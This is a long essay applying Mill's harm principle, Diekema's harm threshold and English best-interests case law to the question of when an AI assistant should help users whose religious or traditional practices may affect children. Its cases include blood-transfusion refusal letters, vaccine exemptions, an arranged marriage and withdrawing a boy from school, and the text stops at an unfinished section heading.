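# Harm to others as the limit on an AI assistant's deference to religious and traditional practices

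## When respecting a user's way of life affects someone else

People who live by a religion or an inherited tradition sometimes ask an AI assistant for help that makes sense only within that way of life, such as recipes for a fast, the order of prayers at a burial, or a note to an employer about a holy day. Accommodation means helping such a user follow the practice without contesting it. This usually harms no one, and the assistant has no reason to argue.

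Respecting a user's way of life sometimes harms a third party, meaning anyone other than the user who is affected by what the user does, including the user's own child. Philosophers, judges and doctors have long worked on such conflicts, but they mostly asked when a state or a hospital may overrule someone. An assistant can't overrule anyone. It can only help, decline, or help differently, so the older answers need some adjusting before they apply to it.

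### The same refusal for two patients

Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination, have long refused blood transfusions because of a literal reading of the Bible. If a Witness facing surgery asks an assistant to help her write a document refusing blood, she is an adult making a decision about her own body, and she knows she might die. Courts take such refusals seriously. In *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated a Witness's right to private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion, after doctors gave her blood in emergency surgery despite her refusal. The judges objected to the authorities' decision-making process, which had omitted essential information about her recorded wishes, so the ruling does not forbid overriding an adult's refusal in every case.

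A week later, the same woman asks for the same document for her six-year-old daughter. The wording could be almost identical and her faith is just as sincere, but courts treat a child's case differently. *Baby given blood transfusion despite mother's objections on religious grounds* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that doctors transfused a baby after a High Court ruling. The court heard that religious views deserve "utmost respect" but should not prevent life-saving treatment.

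The best-known statement of the contrast is much older. In *Prince v. Massachusetts*, Rutledge (1944) wrote for the US Supreme Court that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves, but it does not follow that they may "make martyrs of their children" before the children are old enough to choose. That sentence has since been applied to situations very different from the one in the case. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, had let her nine-year-old niece offer religious magazines on a street corner in the evening, against the state's child labour law. The sentence states the principle well, but it is rather weak authority on blood transfusions, because nobody in the case was ill and Rutledge added that the ruling did not extend beyond the facts before him.

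Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) dates the Witnesses' Governing Body's announcement of a change in doctrine to 18 September 2026. According to O'Sullivan (2026), in *Why Jehovah's Witnesses Said No to Transfusions (And What Just Changed)*, each believer may now decide by conscience whether to accept red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets, while whole blood from another person remains forbidden. Since laboratories almost always separate donated blood into those components before a hospital uses it, the change applies to most ordinary transfusions. The denomination no longer requires a Witness mother to refuse red cells for her daughter, so a refusal now rests on the mother's own conscience. The contrast between the two patients remains and is, if anything, sharper, because a six-year-old has no settled conscience on the matter and the decision has to rest on someone else's.

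### Self-regarding and other-regarding choices

A self-regarding choice seriously affects only the competent adult who makes it, while an other-regarding choice seriously affects someone else. The usual form of this distinction comes from *On Liberty* by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1859). He argued that people should have full freedom in whatever affects only themselves "directly, and in the first instance", and also in what affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

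If the mother dies because she refused blood, her daughter loses a parent, so even an adult's refusal is arguably not just her own business. Mill considered this objection in a later chapter of *On Liberty* and accepted much of it, agreeing that people who harm themselves can badly affect those close to them. But he stopped treating conduct as self-regarding only where it breaches "a distinct and assignable obligation" to someone, or brings a definite risk of damage to an individual or the public. His example is a man whose drinking leaves him unable to support his family. Others may blame and even punish him for failing his family, but not for drinking. Mill thought society could tolerate merely contingent harm for the sake of freedom.

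By that test, the mother's refusal for herself does not affect only her, and a strict reader could count her duty to her daughter against it. But any harm to the daughter comes indirectly, through the mother's choice about her own body, whereas refusing on the daughter's behalf harms her directly.

The mother's consent does not amount to her daughter's. Mill argued that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that the thing chosen is desirable, or at least endurable, to that person. The mother's decision is therefore evidence of what she can endure, but very little evidence of what her daughter can, since the daughter may grow up devout, leave the faith at twenty, or never think about it much. Parents have the authority to decide for their children because somebody must and because parents usually look after their children well, but that authority does not make the parent's convictions the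 child's.

Justice Robert Jackson, writing separately from Rutledge in the *Prince* case, thought that religious activities which concern "only members of the faith" should be as nearly absolutely free as anything can be, with limits starting where the activities collide with the liberties of others or of the public. The street-corner niece was a Witness too, which leaves it unclear whether she was one of these "others". A believer's child is one from birth if the word means every other person, but not if it means only people outside the faith. Much of the disagreement about accommodation depends on this choice, and Mill firmly counts the child as a separate person.

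The user's age can complicate these cases further. The Irish Times, in *Pregnant girl (16) can be given treatment despite religious objection* (2026), described a girl in late pregnancy who did not want a blood transfusion and whose Jehovah's Witness parents supported her. Her gynaecologist thought she understood transfusions and the possible consequences of refusing one, but could not truly weigh the information because of her beliefs. Judge Mark Heslin gave weight to her views as those of a maturing adolescent but still allowed all appropriate treatment. The girl told her court-appointed guardian that she had always held a strong view about blood, but that it would be easier if someone else made the decision, though she would still feel guilty. She was content for her baby to have blood if the baby needed it, so she applied her objection only to herself.

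### What Mill's principle limits

Under Mill's harm principle, society may use power over a member of a civilised community against his will only "to prevent harm to others", not for his own physical or moral good. Mill meant the principle to cover both legal penalties and what he called the moral coercion of public opinion. It does not restrict reasoning with someone, persuading him or entreating him, because none of these compels him.

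Harm to others can justify interference, but it does not always do so. Mill pointed out that whoever wins a competitive examination causes loss to the losers, and nobody thinks the state should intervene. He never defined harm precisely. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later proposed defining it as a setback to a person's interests.

Mill excluded two groups from the harm principle's protection, and both exclusions matter for religious and traditional practices. The first group was children, whom he thought adults must guard "against their own actions as well as against external injury", so a six-year-old's own refusal would not settle the matter. The second was people in what he called backward states of society, and he defended despotism over "barbarians" if it improved them. Anyone who uses Mill to judge a minority's customs should know about this second exclusion. The argument about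 children does not depend on it, because children are immature in every culture and the harm principle is coherent without the exclusion of "barbarians".

In the closing chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill criticized how strongly people resist any legal interference with a father's control over his children, as if the children were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself". He argued that a person should be free in his own concerns but not "in acting for another", under the pretext that the other's affairs are his own. His main example was schooling, which he wanted the state to require for every child while leaving parents to choose where and how.

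Mill's harm principle concerns when force is legitimate, so it doesn't tell an assistant when to decline a request. If an assistant won't draft the mother's letter, she can write it herself, ask a friend or use a different program. Mill allowed private people to avoid someone whose conduct they dislike, and to prefer others to him in "optional good offices". Taken literally, then, the harm principle would permit an assistant to turn away even the adult Witness who wants her own refusal in writing. That would be a poor way to treat her, but for reasons of usefulness and respect that the principle doesn't supply. A risk to the daughter also doesn't imply that the assistant must refuse the mother. An assistant has to decide what kind of help is decent, and developers now publish their own rules on that.

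Mill's argument still partly applies to AI assistants. He worried at least as much about the pressure of prevailing opinion as about magistrates, and a handful of assistants that all refused to help with the same customs would put more pressure on people than one unhelpful neighbour does. The comparison is limited, though, because the user remains free to act. Mill also granted that giving advice is a social act, but held that "whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do". He said this about matters that concern only the person advised, so it doesn't protect someone who helps a user act on a child. Mill was unsure about advisers who make a living by promoting what society considers an evil, such as the keeper of a gambling-house. This doubt hardly applies to a company that sells an assistant, because the company profits from use in general and gains nothing when a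 particular parent refuses a blood transfusion for a child.

Mill's discussion of the sale of poisons comes closest to the situation an assistant faces daily. The seller has a product with many innocent uses and some terrible ones, and cannot tell which buyers intend harm. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in all cases, because this would sometimes make the product impossible to get and always make it more expensive. He accepted a warning label, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous, and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and stated purpose. An assistant can easily do what the label does by adding a relevant fact, which takes nothing away from the user. Relying on a stated purpose, as the register does, works less well because the user may lie.

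### Three cases

A Jehovah's Witness parent has a six-year-old daughter who is due for surgery with a risk of heavy bleeding. The parent asks an assistant to write a letter to the surgical team, explaining the family's beliefs and asking them to operate without blood. The Citizen's *'No blood for my child'* describes a similar real case. A father in South Africa wanted two hospitals to meet him and his church about alternatives to blood for his 14-year-old son, who needed a liver transplant. He said surgeons had managed without transfusion in the boy's earlier operations. Several doctors told the newspaper that a transfusion was essential in a liver transplant, and Shaheda Omar of the Teddy Bear Foundation warned that a three-month delay could amount to medical neglect. Asking for a meeting is reasonable, but the delay may hurt the boy.

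*The exemption letter.* A school requires measles vaccination but accepts a religious exemption, a legal rule that frees people from a general duty because of their faith. A parent asks an assistant to write the letter claiming the exemption. The child goes without protection, as in the hospital letter, but so may people the parent will never meet, such as a classmate with a weak immune system or a baby too young for the vaccine. The risk to any one of them is small. Justice Rutledge cited compulsory vaccination laws in *Prince v. Massachusetts* as a sign that a parent's religious freedom has limits.

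A father wants his 17-year-old daughter to accept the husband her family has chosen, and asks an assistant to help him get her to agree. She is old enough to form and state her own view, and unlike the Irish girl, she may well disagree with her parents. The father's request could fall on either side of Mill's line between persuading and compelling. A letter explaining why the family likes the young man is persuasion, while a letter warning her that she will lose her home is compulsion, though the father might describe both as helping her see sense.

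### What an assistant can do

The choice is wider than yes or no. With the hospital letter, an assistant could respond in any of these ways:

- explain the practice from inside, including the change of September 2026, which the parent may not have heard about;
- write the letter and add facts the parent needs, for instance that methods such as cell salvage, which returns a patient's own lost blood, may be unavailable or not enough in a massive haemorrhage;
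- write part of it, say the request for a meeting and for every blood-saving technique, and leave out a sentence forbidding transfusion even if the child is dying;
- decline the letter and offer another route, such as questions to put to the surgeon or a talk with the hospital's ethics service;
- urge emergency care, if it turns out that the child is bleeding now;
- alert someone outside the conversation.

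Several of these responses can be combined, and they are not listed in order of severity. An assistant can explain a belief accurately alongside any of the others. Adding facts can do more for the child than declining, since a parent who is refused may leave without the letter or the facts. Hedging on or declining a request that the assistant could have met without serious harm is also a failure, which developers call over-refusal. A Jehovah's Witness who only wanted a meeting with the anaesthetist would have good reason to complain of it.

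In the marriage case, partial help might mean a letter that tells the daughter plainly she may say no. Emergency care would not apply unless the father mentions violence or a plan to take her abroad. With the exemption letter, it is hard to see whom an assistant would alert, because the parent is using a procedure the law provides and the people at risk are unidentified.

Alerting someone is also the only response on the list that can lead to the use of force. A call to a child-protection agency may bring a court order, so Mill's principle applies almost as he wrote it, and only harm to someone other than the user can justify the call. Mill said society may require people to help others, including by "interposing to protect the defenceless against ill-usage". He also held people accountable for harm they cause by doing nothing, though he wanted far more caution before compelling anyone on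 that ground. But he had in mind someone who could see what was happening, while an assistant has only one person's typed account of a family and often cannot reach anyone else in it.

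## The harm threshold: accommodate until serious harm is likely

Many paediatric ethicists would leave parents alone until a decision puts the child at significant risk of serious, preventable harm, a point they call the harm threshold. Below that threshold, parents may choose something worse than their doctors recommend, for religious or other reasons, and the state should tolerate the choice. Douglas Diekema, a paediatrician and ethicist in Seattle, gave the view its standard form in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004), drawing on Mill and on Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984).

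### Feinberg on harm and risk

Feinberg defines a person's interests as the things she stands to gain or lose by, such as her health or livelihood. Harm is a setback to one of these interests, and for legal purposes it must also wrong her by violating her rights. In Mill's example, someone who loses a competitive examination suffers a setback, but nobody wrongs him. Nor does anyone wrong a competent adult by leaving her to a risk she has freely accepted, so a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion for herself is not wronged. The same reasoning does not cover her six-year-old, who has not accepted the risk.

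Parents who refuse treatment usually create a risk of harm rather than a certainty, and Feinberg gave maxims for weighing risks. The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before the law may interfere, and a very probable harm can justify interference even if it is fairly mild. The value of the risky conduct, to the person who engages in it and to others, counts against interference. This could help religious parents, since a rite central to a family's life has more value than a convenience. But it probably shouldn't help them much, because the child runs the risk while the parents get much of the value.

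Taylor (2023), in *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle*, found a gap in Diekema's use of Feinberg and Mill. Diekema needs serious harm to be necessary for interference, so that the state tolerates anything milder. Feinberg called harm to others "always a good reason" for a penal law, which makes harm sufficient for some kinds of interference but leaves room for other grounds. Mill did make harm necessary, but he set no level of severity. On Taylor's reading, Mill cared about the kind of harm, specifically whether it came from failing in a duty owed to someone. A parent who fails in such a duty might then be open to interference over less than serious harm. That reading fits Mill's remark about "a distinct and assignable obligation" fairly well. If Taylor is right, Mill gives little support to the harm threshold, which has to rest on Diekema's own reasons for leaving parents alone.

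### Why "best interests" is the wrong trigger

The best interests standard requires whoever decides for a child to choose what is best for that child, and courts and hospitals often cite it when they overrule parents. Diekema thinks it is the wrong test for that purpose, partly because it is hard to apply. Hardly anyone disputes a transfusion that will save a child's life, but it is much less clear whether parents violate the standard by refusing surgery for a cleft lip. Jehovah's Witness parents may sincerely believe that refusing blood is best for their child, because they take into account the loss of salvation, and the standard gives a judge no way to decide whose idea of "best" to use. Doctors also tend to reduce a child's interests to medical ones. Diekema says that when they discuss leukaemia, they often stress that chemotherapy improves the chance of survival and underrate what it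 puts a child through.

Diekema's best argument is that nobody holds parents to what is best for their children. Most children would benefit from a college education, but no law makes parents provide one. Diekema admits that taking his children on the drive to get his morning coffee is not in their best interest, given the risks of the road, but few people would say he must stay at home. Parents with several children often have to put one child's interests below another's. Since ordinary good parents regularly fail the best-interest test, courts can't use it to decide which parents to overrule.

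Diekema also gives reasons for leaving parents discretion. Most parents care about their children and know them better than outsiders do. They can usually weigh the family's competing needs better too, and they should be free to raise children by their own values. Families also need some freedom from intrusion to flourish. These reasons apply to a religious upbringing as much as to any other, but they give little support to a decision that may kill the child.

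Diekema adds that American courts already work this way, whatever they call the test. They have generally ruled against parents when a child's life was in danger and deferred to them when the danger was not imminent. Some defenders of the best interests standard say it never demanded the literal best, only a wise choice among the alternatives, made with the child in mind. Diekema thinks anyone who says this has stopped using a best interests standard and needs some other threshold.

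### Eight conditions for overruling a parent

Diekema proposes eight conditions for forcing treatment on a child over the parents' objections:

1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. The comparison is with the other options, so a refusal that leaves the child's chances much as they were does not count. Serious harm includes death, loss of health and being deprived of basic needs.
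2. The harm is imminent. If it isn't, doctors should keep working with the parents without confrontation.
3. The refused treatment is necessary to prevent the harm.
4. The treatment has proven efficacy. Experts should agree that it is likely to work, so the state should not force an experimental therapy on anyone.
5. The treatment would leave the child clearly better off than the parents' choice would. Diekema counts the side effects here, and also the damage that interference does to the family.
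6. No less intrusive option would prevent the harm. If parents fear that painkillers will kill their child, who has cancer, doctors should try something like hypnosis first, but they shouldn't withhold narcotics if it fails. Most of the time the child should stay at home.
7. The state would intervene in all similar cases.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

When Diekema applies the list to transfusions, he uses six of the conditions to decide whether the state may intervene, and the other two, imminence and the search for a less intrusive option, to help decide when and how. Some children need blood at once, while others can wait for a discussion with church elders or a review of bloodless techniques. This reading is sensible because a strict imminence rule would require doctors to wait while a slow disease became untreatable.

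The requirement to treat similar cases alike matters most for religious families. Diekema says a parent's reasons should not affect whether the state intervenes. Parents who refuse blood because they fear contamination should get the same answer as Jehovah's Witnesses, since the danger to the child is the same. Under this rule, religious parents receive no exemption and face no extra suspicion. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Doctrinal Incoherence and the Harm Principle in Parental Medical Decision-Making* argues that American constitutional law currently lacks this consistency. It says two cases, one of them *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), were decided on ideology when they should have been decided on risk to the child, and it calls for restoring the harm principle as the threshold.

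Not everyone accepts that parents' reasons are irrelevant. Bioethics Today's *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses* discusses an article by Moore and Caruso Brown, who hold that these reasons have ethical as well as clinical significance. Reasons clearly matter when clinicians talk with parents. Parents who refuse surgery for a twisted testicle because they think it causes infertility often change their minds when they learn the facts. But a parent who refuses a transfusion because she fears for her child's soul isn't doing so for lack of medical information. She may also say that the transfusion is the serious harm, and clinicians can't refute her by listing medical outcomes.

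On Diekema's scheme, the agreement of most parents is one of the conditions the state must meet before it uses force, so it is necessary but not sufficient. This helps protect minorities, whose customs the majority may find unreasonable simply because they are strange.

### Two refusals of antibiotics

Suppose parents refuse antibiotics for a three-year-old with a mild ear infection because they distrust the drugs, not for religious reasons. Most such infections clear up on their own within days, and doctors often suggest waiting. The refusal does not significantly raise the likelihood of serious harm, so the case does not meet the first condition for forcing treatment. It would fail several others too. The parents can give a painkiller and go back to the doctor if the child gets worse, and very few other parents would want a judge involved. Someone who applied the best-interests standard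 literally might still object if the drug would probably spare the child some pain.

Now the same parents refuse antibiotics for the same child, who has bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. It can kill within a day and can leave survivors deaf or with brain damage. Antibiotics are the established treatment and have no effective substitute, and their side effects are minor compared with the disease. This case meets every condition and leaves hardly any time to persuade the parents.

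Doctors often have to decide before they know which disease a child has. A feverish child with a stiff neck may only have a passing virus, so serious harm is far from certain. Under Feinberg's maxims, a modest probability is still enough to act on because the possible harm is so grave. The conditions apply to a child's situation on a given day, since an ear infection can spread and a refusal of treatment that was harmless at first may become dangerous within days.

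Colin Newmark's case was much harder. He was a young boy in Delaware with Burkitt's lymphoma, a cancer, and his Christian Scientist parents refused chemotherapy that offered him a less than 40% chance of survival. According to Diekema, refusal raised his risk of death from about 60% to 100%, a few days' delay would have made things worse, and no other treatment was likely to help. The Delaware Supreme Court still sided with the parents, because the treatment was itself dangerous and offered too little benefit to justify overriding them. Diekema says one could disagree with that calculation, but that the court asked the right question and rightly ignored the parents' religious motive. By contrast, *New Ethical Guidance on Pediatric Decision Making* reports that recent consensus recommendations would justify requiring chemotherapy for a six-year-old with acute lymphocytic leukaemia and a 90%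 chance of five-year survival. The eight conditions don't specify where between 40% and 90% the answer changes. A person could accept all of them and still think the Delaware court was wrong, because a nearly 40% chance of survival is a large benefit when the alternative is certain death.

### Birchley's objection and the replies

Birchley (2015), in *Harm is all you need*, argued that replacing one vague test with another gains nothing. English courts already apply a harm threshold when deciding whether to take a child from its parents, so he compared four such cases. Each involved a childless couple of African origin who lived in Britain and attended a charismatic church. The couples had gone to clinics in Africa for unconventional fertility treatment, and each came home with a baby who DNA tests showed was not the woman's. The women were convinced that the babies were theirs, and the care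 they gave seemed exemplary. In one case the judge thought the boy was at risk of harm from growing up with a false belief in his miraculous birth, and the court removed him permanently. In two others, according to press reports, the couples kept the child. English judges have also disagreed on whether a child's cultural background should affect how serious a harm is, which makes the threshold less likely to settle disputes about custom.

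These cases are an odd sample. They concern a child's home rather than medical treatment, and in one of them the judge did find harm but thought someone other than the couple had inflicted it, so the disagreement was as much about blame as about harm. Still, the cases show that "serious harm" needs interpretation.

Birchley also thinks the threshold is too narrow. It suits cases of cruelty or neglect, which people can condemn without a theory, but it fits badly when devoted parents are mistaken. When parents and doctors disagree about stopping a dying child's life support, people can't even agree on whether death would be a harm. If harm is the only permitted ground for intervening, people will stretch the word to cover every consideration they think important, and the harm standard will become as complicated as the best interests standard. Calling a decision harmful also accuses the parents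 who made it. In recent cases, English judges have not described religious refusals of blood as harm, and Birchley suspects that they avoid the word out of sympathy for the parents.

Diekema had already conceded in 2004 that people must interpret words like "significant" and "serious". He said that the main fault of best interests was that it was the wrong standard, and that its subjectivity was a lesser fault. Wilkinson and Nair (2015), in *Harm isn't all you need*, distinguish what parents ought to do from what the law should permit, and base the case for the threshold on that difference. McDougall also replied, arguing that parents have a valid moral claim to make decisions that are not harmful, so the threshold can be right in principle even if it is blurred in practice. Foster's reply defended the threshold's existing, limited role in English law. Birchley (2016) answered all three replies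 together in *The harm threshold and parents’ obligation to benefit their children*.

In his answer, Birchley admits that the two tests would give different results if everyone shared a ranked list of harms and interests, but says that no such list exists. He argues that medical benefits differ from other goods parents choose for their children. People can reasonably disagree about French lessons or lacrosse, but a child needs health for almost any life, and we know far more about what promotes it. He concludes that parents are obliged to accept treatment that benefits their child. This argument is convincing for insulin but much less so for an antibiotic that may shorten an earache.

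The two sides also discussed a case based on Wilkinson's experience as a doctor. Parents who deeply distrusted medicine refused a vitamin K injection for their newborn, which left the baby with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophic harm. Wilkinson did not seek a court order. He and Nair defend this decision by citing medical uncertainty, the parents' own interests and the freedom parents have in other matters. Birchley agrees with the decision but rejects those reasons. He thinks overruling the parents would have been only a small burden on them, and that the real reason not to was to keep them in contact with doctors in case a more likely danger arose. Such a danger did arise when the child later needed antibiotics.

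Birchley makes a fair case that the threshold is no clearer than its rival, though this does not show that it is worse. In court the choice between them may matter little. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* compares English, Dutch and German case law and concludes that outcomes would stay much the same if English judges adopted the threshold. One reason is that disputes reaching court already involve a great deal of harm. The barrister Victoria Butler-Cole takes a similar view in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, which also cites Birchley's warning that the change might be radical and give doctors more control. Unlike a court, an assistant also hears about earaches and missed check-ups. In those mild cases the two standards diverge, because the best interests standard counts every small loss to the child and the threshold ignores most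 of them.

### How far the principles converge

Diekema and colleagues (2024), in *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making*, argue that much of the conflict between rival principles is superficial, because the principles sometimes lead to the same guidance and are often meant for different problems or background conditions. The paper builds on a three-day symposium in June 2022, where 17 scholars debated what should guide parents and clinicians in American paediatric care (described in Saint Louis University's *Pediatric Medical Decision Making*). Salter, Hester and colleagues (2023) published the symposium's six recommendations in *Pediatric decision making*.

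In *New Ethical Guidance*, Diekema uses best interests to describe the optimum that parents and doctors should aim for, and the harm principle to mark the point where a refusal becomes unacceptable. The ethicist Lynn Gillam calls the space between them the zone of parental discretion, where decisions are, in the words of *Hearing Parents’ Voices*, "good enough". *Ethics Conference Salter Handout* (Salter, 2026) keeps Diekema's test for refusals but adds separate guidance on how doctors should deal with the family, including how directive to be.

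This division of labour helps resolve the disagreement over which standard is correct, but only in part. In the vitamin K case both sides would leave the parents alone, but if there were no danger of losing touch with them, Birchley's reasons would favour overruling them and Wilkinson's would not. The consensus recommendations also cover only children from infancy through primary school. They deliberately leave out newborns and adolescents, so they apply to the six-year-old facing surgery but not to the 17-year-old whose father has chosen her a husband.

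### From overruling a parent to helping one

Diekema wrote his conditions for judges and for doctors deciding whether to involve the state. He set a high threshold largely because state intervention gives strangers control of a child's treatment, and sometimes of the child. An assistant that declines to write a letter does far less damage to a family, so there is good reason to think it may decline at a lower level of risk than the state needs before it intervenes.

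Some ethicists use the threshold outside the courts. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity* applies it to the duties of a democratic state, but quotes Mark Navin's contrary view that the threshold is for clinicians deciding "what to do when they think that parents are not choosing well". Clinicians who tolerate a decision can still argue against it. Lainie Friedman Ross, one of the ethicists behind the consensus recommendations, says in *New Ethical Guidance* that doctors need not accept a refusal at once and may try to change the parents' minds, turning to the state only as a last resort. An assistant that accommodates a practice goes further than tolerating it, because it actively helps, so a risk too small to justify a court order may still be large enough to justify speaking up.

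The assistant's position also differs from that of a doctor whose advice parents reject. Children's Mercy's *Pediatric Bioethics* separates disputes in which parents decline a recommended treatment from those in which they request something that doctors doubt will help. *Settling for second best* deals with parents who ask for an inferior substitute, which the doctor must decide whether to provide. When parents ask the assistant for help with a letter refusing antibiotics, they are declining treatment from the hospital but requesting help from the assistant. A test designed only for refusals therefore doesn't fully settle whether the assistant should help.

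There are reasons not to lower the threshold very far. The argument that parents know their child better than outsiders do is stronger against an assistant than against a doctor, since the assistant has never seen the child and can't check a diagnosis. It will often misjudge whether a treatment is necessary or worth its side effects. Birchley's point about staying in contact also applies, because a parent who is lectured or turned away over a tiny risk may not come back when the child has a fever and a stiff neck. So does his worry about language, since a parent who reads that she is "harming" her child may stop reading before the useful part.

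Some of the conditions need changing before an assistant can use them. When a harm is distant, the state should usually wait, but an assistant may have only one conversation with the parent, so it should mention the danger then. An assistant's less intrusive options include adding facts or writing part of a letter, and it should prefer these to declining the whole request. Treating similar cases alike matters even more for an assistant than for a court, because the same model answers many parents. If it would help a secular parent who distrusts antibiotics, it should help a religious parent whose child runs the same risk. Alerting the authorities may bring in the state, so it should have to meet Diekema's conditions in full rather than the lower bar.

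On this approach, an assistant should help the parents who want to wait out a mild ear infection and tell them which symptoms mean the child needs a doctor. It could also help with the vitamin K refusal if it states the 1 in 10,000 risk plainly and says what the injection prevents. It should not write a letter refusing antibiotics for meningitis, and it should urge the parents to get the child to hospital immediately. Colin Newmark's parents would be a harder case. Helping them put their case to his doctors seems defensible, because a state supreme court eventually agreed with them and because a letter to a hospital leaves the decision with people who can examine the child. Helping them plan how to keep him away from doctors would remove that safeguard.

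## Views that put the child's interests first and set an earlier limit

The harm threshold leaves parents free to make choices that are bad for a child but not dangerous. Suppose a father in a traditional farming community asks an assistant to help him write to his son's school. The boy is fourteen and doing well there, but his father wants him to leave next month to work on the farm, as boys in the community have always done. Local law permits this. The boy won't go hungry or lose his health, and anything else he loses may not show for years, so an assistant that followed Diekema's conditions would write the letter. English judges and several philosophers would set the limit earlier.

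### The best interests standard in English courts

The Children Act 1989 requires English courts to make a child's welfare their "paramount consideration" when deciding any question about the child's upbringing. *Gard and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2017), a European Court of Human Rights decision, quotes the main rules that English judges apply to disputes over medical treatment. The judge decides independently and does not ask whether the parents' decision was reasonable. Best interests include emotional and sensory interests as well as medical ones. There is a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life, though enough suffering can outweigh it. Parents' views can be valuable evidence because parents often know the child well. Their own wishes are "wholly irrelevant", except for what they show about the relationship's value to the child.

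That last rule is hard on religious parents. A judge can presumably consider what belonging to a faith does for a child, since that is part of the child's emotional life, but how devout the parents are makes no difference to the decision.

Charlie Gard was a baby with a rare mitochondrial disease. He depended on a ventilator, could no longer move his arms or legs, and had severe brain damage. His parents wanted to take him to the United States for nucleoside therapy, which nobody had tried on a human or a mouse with his mutation. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London asked the High Court to declare that withdrawing ventilation was in his best interests, and in April 2017 the judge agreed.

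On appeal, the parents argued that a court may decide based on the child's best interests if parents refuse what doctors recommend and have no viable alternative. If the parents do have one, they argued, a court should overrule them only when their plan would probably cause the child significant harm. They relied on *Re King*, a 2014 case in which a judge had let parents choose between two forms of radiotherapy, and pointed to the harm test that English courts use when taking children into care.

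The Court of Appeal rejected this in May 2017. The therapy offered Charlie no benefit, so it was not a viable alternative and the proposed distinction did not arise. In *Re King* the judge had deferred to the parents because neither treatment was better than the other, and the best interests standard already allows this. The court also stated the general principle that the child's best interests must prevail even when parents disagree "for the best of motives". It thought the parents would have lost under their own test, because keeping Charlie on a ventilator with no prospect of improvement would prolong his suffering.

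The parents would have lost under either standard, so the case is a less decisive test of the two than its fame suggests. English law has still followed it. The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal, saying that the child's interests must prevail if they conflict with the parents'. New Law Journal's *Gard and others v United Kingdom* (2017) reports that the Strasbourg judges then declared the family's complaints inadmissible and found the interference with family life "necessary in a democratic society".

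David Archard, Emma Cave and Joe Brierley defend the English position in *How should we decide how to treat the child*. They explain that the rule for care orders doesn't apply to treatment decisions because a care order changes the parents' rights radically and often for years, while a ruling on treatment settles one question. They also list policy reasons that the Court of Appeal accepted. A significant harm test would bring many more cases to court, as parents tried to show that a second-rate therapy would do no serious damage. It would also conflict with professional guidance that lets doctors stop treatment when a child can no longer benefit from continued life. The lawyers Katie Gollop and Sarah Pope add that a hospital would have to allege harm before a judge could hear the case, which is close to Birchley's point about language.

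Archard and his co-authors also found a hidden assumption in the harm threshold. If parents and doctors prefer different treatments and agree that neither is seriously harmful, the threshold alone does not settle who should choose. It favours the parents only if we already presume that they should decide, and that presumption needs its own defence. The usual defence is that parents know their child best, but knowing a child differs from knowing what is good for him. The farmer may know better than any teacher that his son is restless indoors and gentle with animals, yet have little idea what the exams his son would miss will be worth in ten years.

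Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. It applies to legislatures, administrative authorities and public or private welfare institutions as well as courts, so it covers much more than the Children Act does. Its wording is weaker, though, because there can be several primary considerations but only one paramount one. The Supreme Court cited the Convention in the Gard case when it called the child's welfare paramount, which goes further than the Convention's wording. A company that sells an AI assistant is hardly a welfare institution, so Article 3 probably doesn't bind it. But "a primary consideration" is still a better moral guide for an assistant than "paramount", because the assistant also has obligations to the user.

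In the farming case, an assistant guided by the child's best interests would consider what the boy himself thinks, as English judges do. In *S (Wardship: Removal to Ghana)*, a 2025 Court of Appeal case, a boy had been duped into going to Ghana and had tried hard to get back. Everyone agreed that he was mature enough for the judge to consider his views when deciding on his welfare. The assistant could ask the father whether his son wants to leave school, say that staying until the exams would probably serve him better, and offer to draft a request for a reduced timetable. If it applied the standard literally, it would refuse to write the withdrawal letter unless leaving was the best option for the boy.

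An assistant is badly placed to make that last judgement. In Charlie Gard's case, the High Court heard three days of evidence, obtained four second opinions and appointed an independent guardian to speak for him, and the judge visited him in hospital. The assistant has only a few paragraphs from the father. It can consider his son's interests and ask about them, but it can't claim to know what is best for the boy.

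### Good enough parenting

Saunders (2020), in *A sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle*, agrees with Diekema that nobody really holds parents to what is best, but thinks Diekema had no good reason to replace that standard with harm. When parents move to another town for work, their child has to change schools and leave friends behind, and may end up significantly worse off than if they had stayed. On most accounts this is a harm, but nobody should stop the move if the child still has a good life overall. If parents owe their children benefits, they may also seriously fail a child without harming him, by leaving him no better or worse off.

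Saunders argues that it is circular to defend the harm threshold by calling every serious parental failure a harm. If "harmful" only means "bad enough to justify stepping in", it can't explain why stepping in is justified.

Saunders proposes a sufficiency threshold, under which outsiders may interfere only when parents' decisions are not good enough. Gillam also used the phrase "good enough" for her zone of parental discretion, but her zone ends where harm begins. Saunders thinks parenting may stop being adequate before or after that point, so his limit is not always the earlier one. He might let a family make a disruptive move that someone strict about harm would question.

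He argues that the best interests standard can't be more precise than his harm threshold, because anyone applying that standard has to assess benefits as well as harms. He does not claim that his threshold is easier to apply. Archard and his co-authors answer that "best" at least marks a definite point, while somebody has to decide where harm becomes "significant". It is often easier to say which of two options is better than to say whether one of them is bad enough. But this only helps people who agree on how to rank the options, and the farmer and the school probably don't.

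On Saunders's view, what will replace school matters most in the farm case, whereas under the harm threshold the assistant would have no reason to ask about it. If the father plans to teach his son accounts and animal care and to keep up the boy's reading, the assistant could write the letter without comment. If he plans only a working day of farm labour, the assistant could help him plan a proper course of learning and hold back the letter until he has one.

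Saunders leaves open whether "good enough" is the same for every child or depends on what is available. An education that stopped at fourteen was plenty for most farmers a century ago but may be too little where schooling is free until eighteen. He also doesn't say who should set the standard, which matters because most people in a community where everyone leaves school at fourteen will think that is late enough.

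### What parents owe their children

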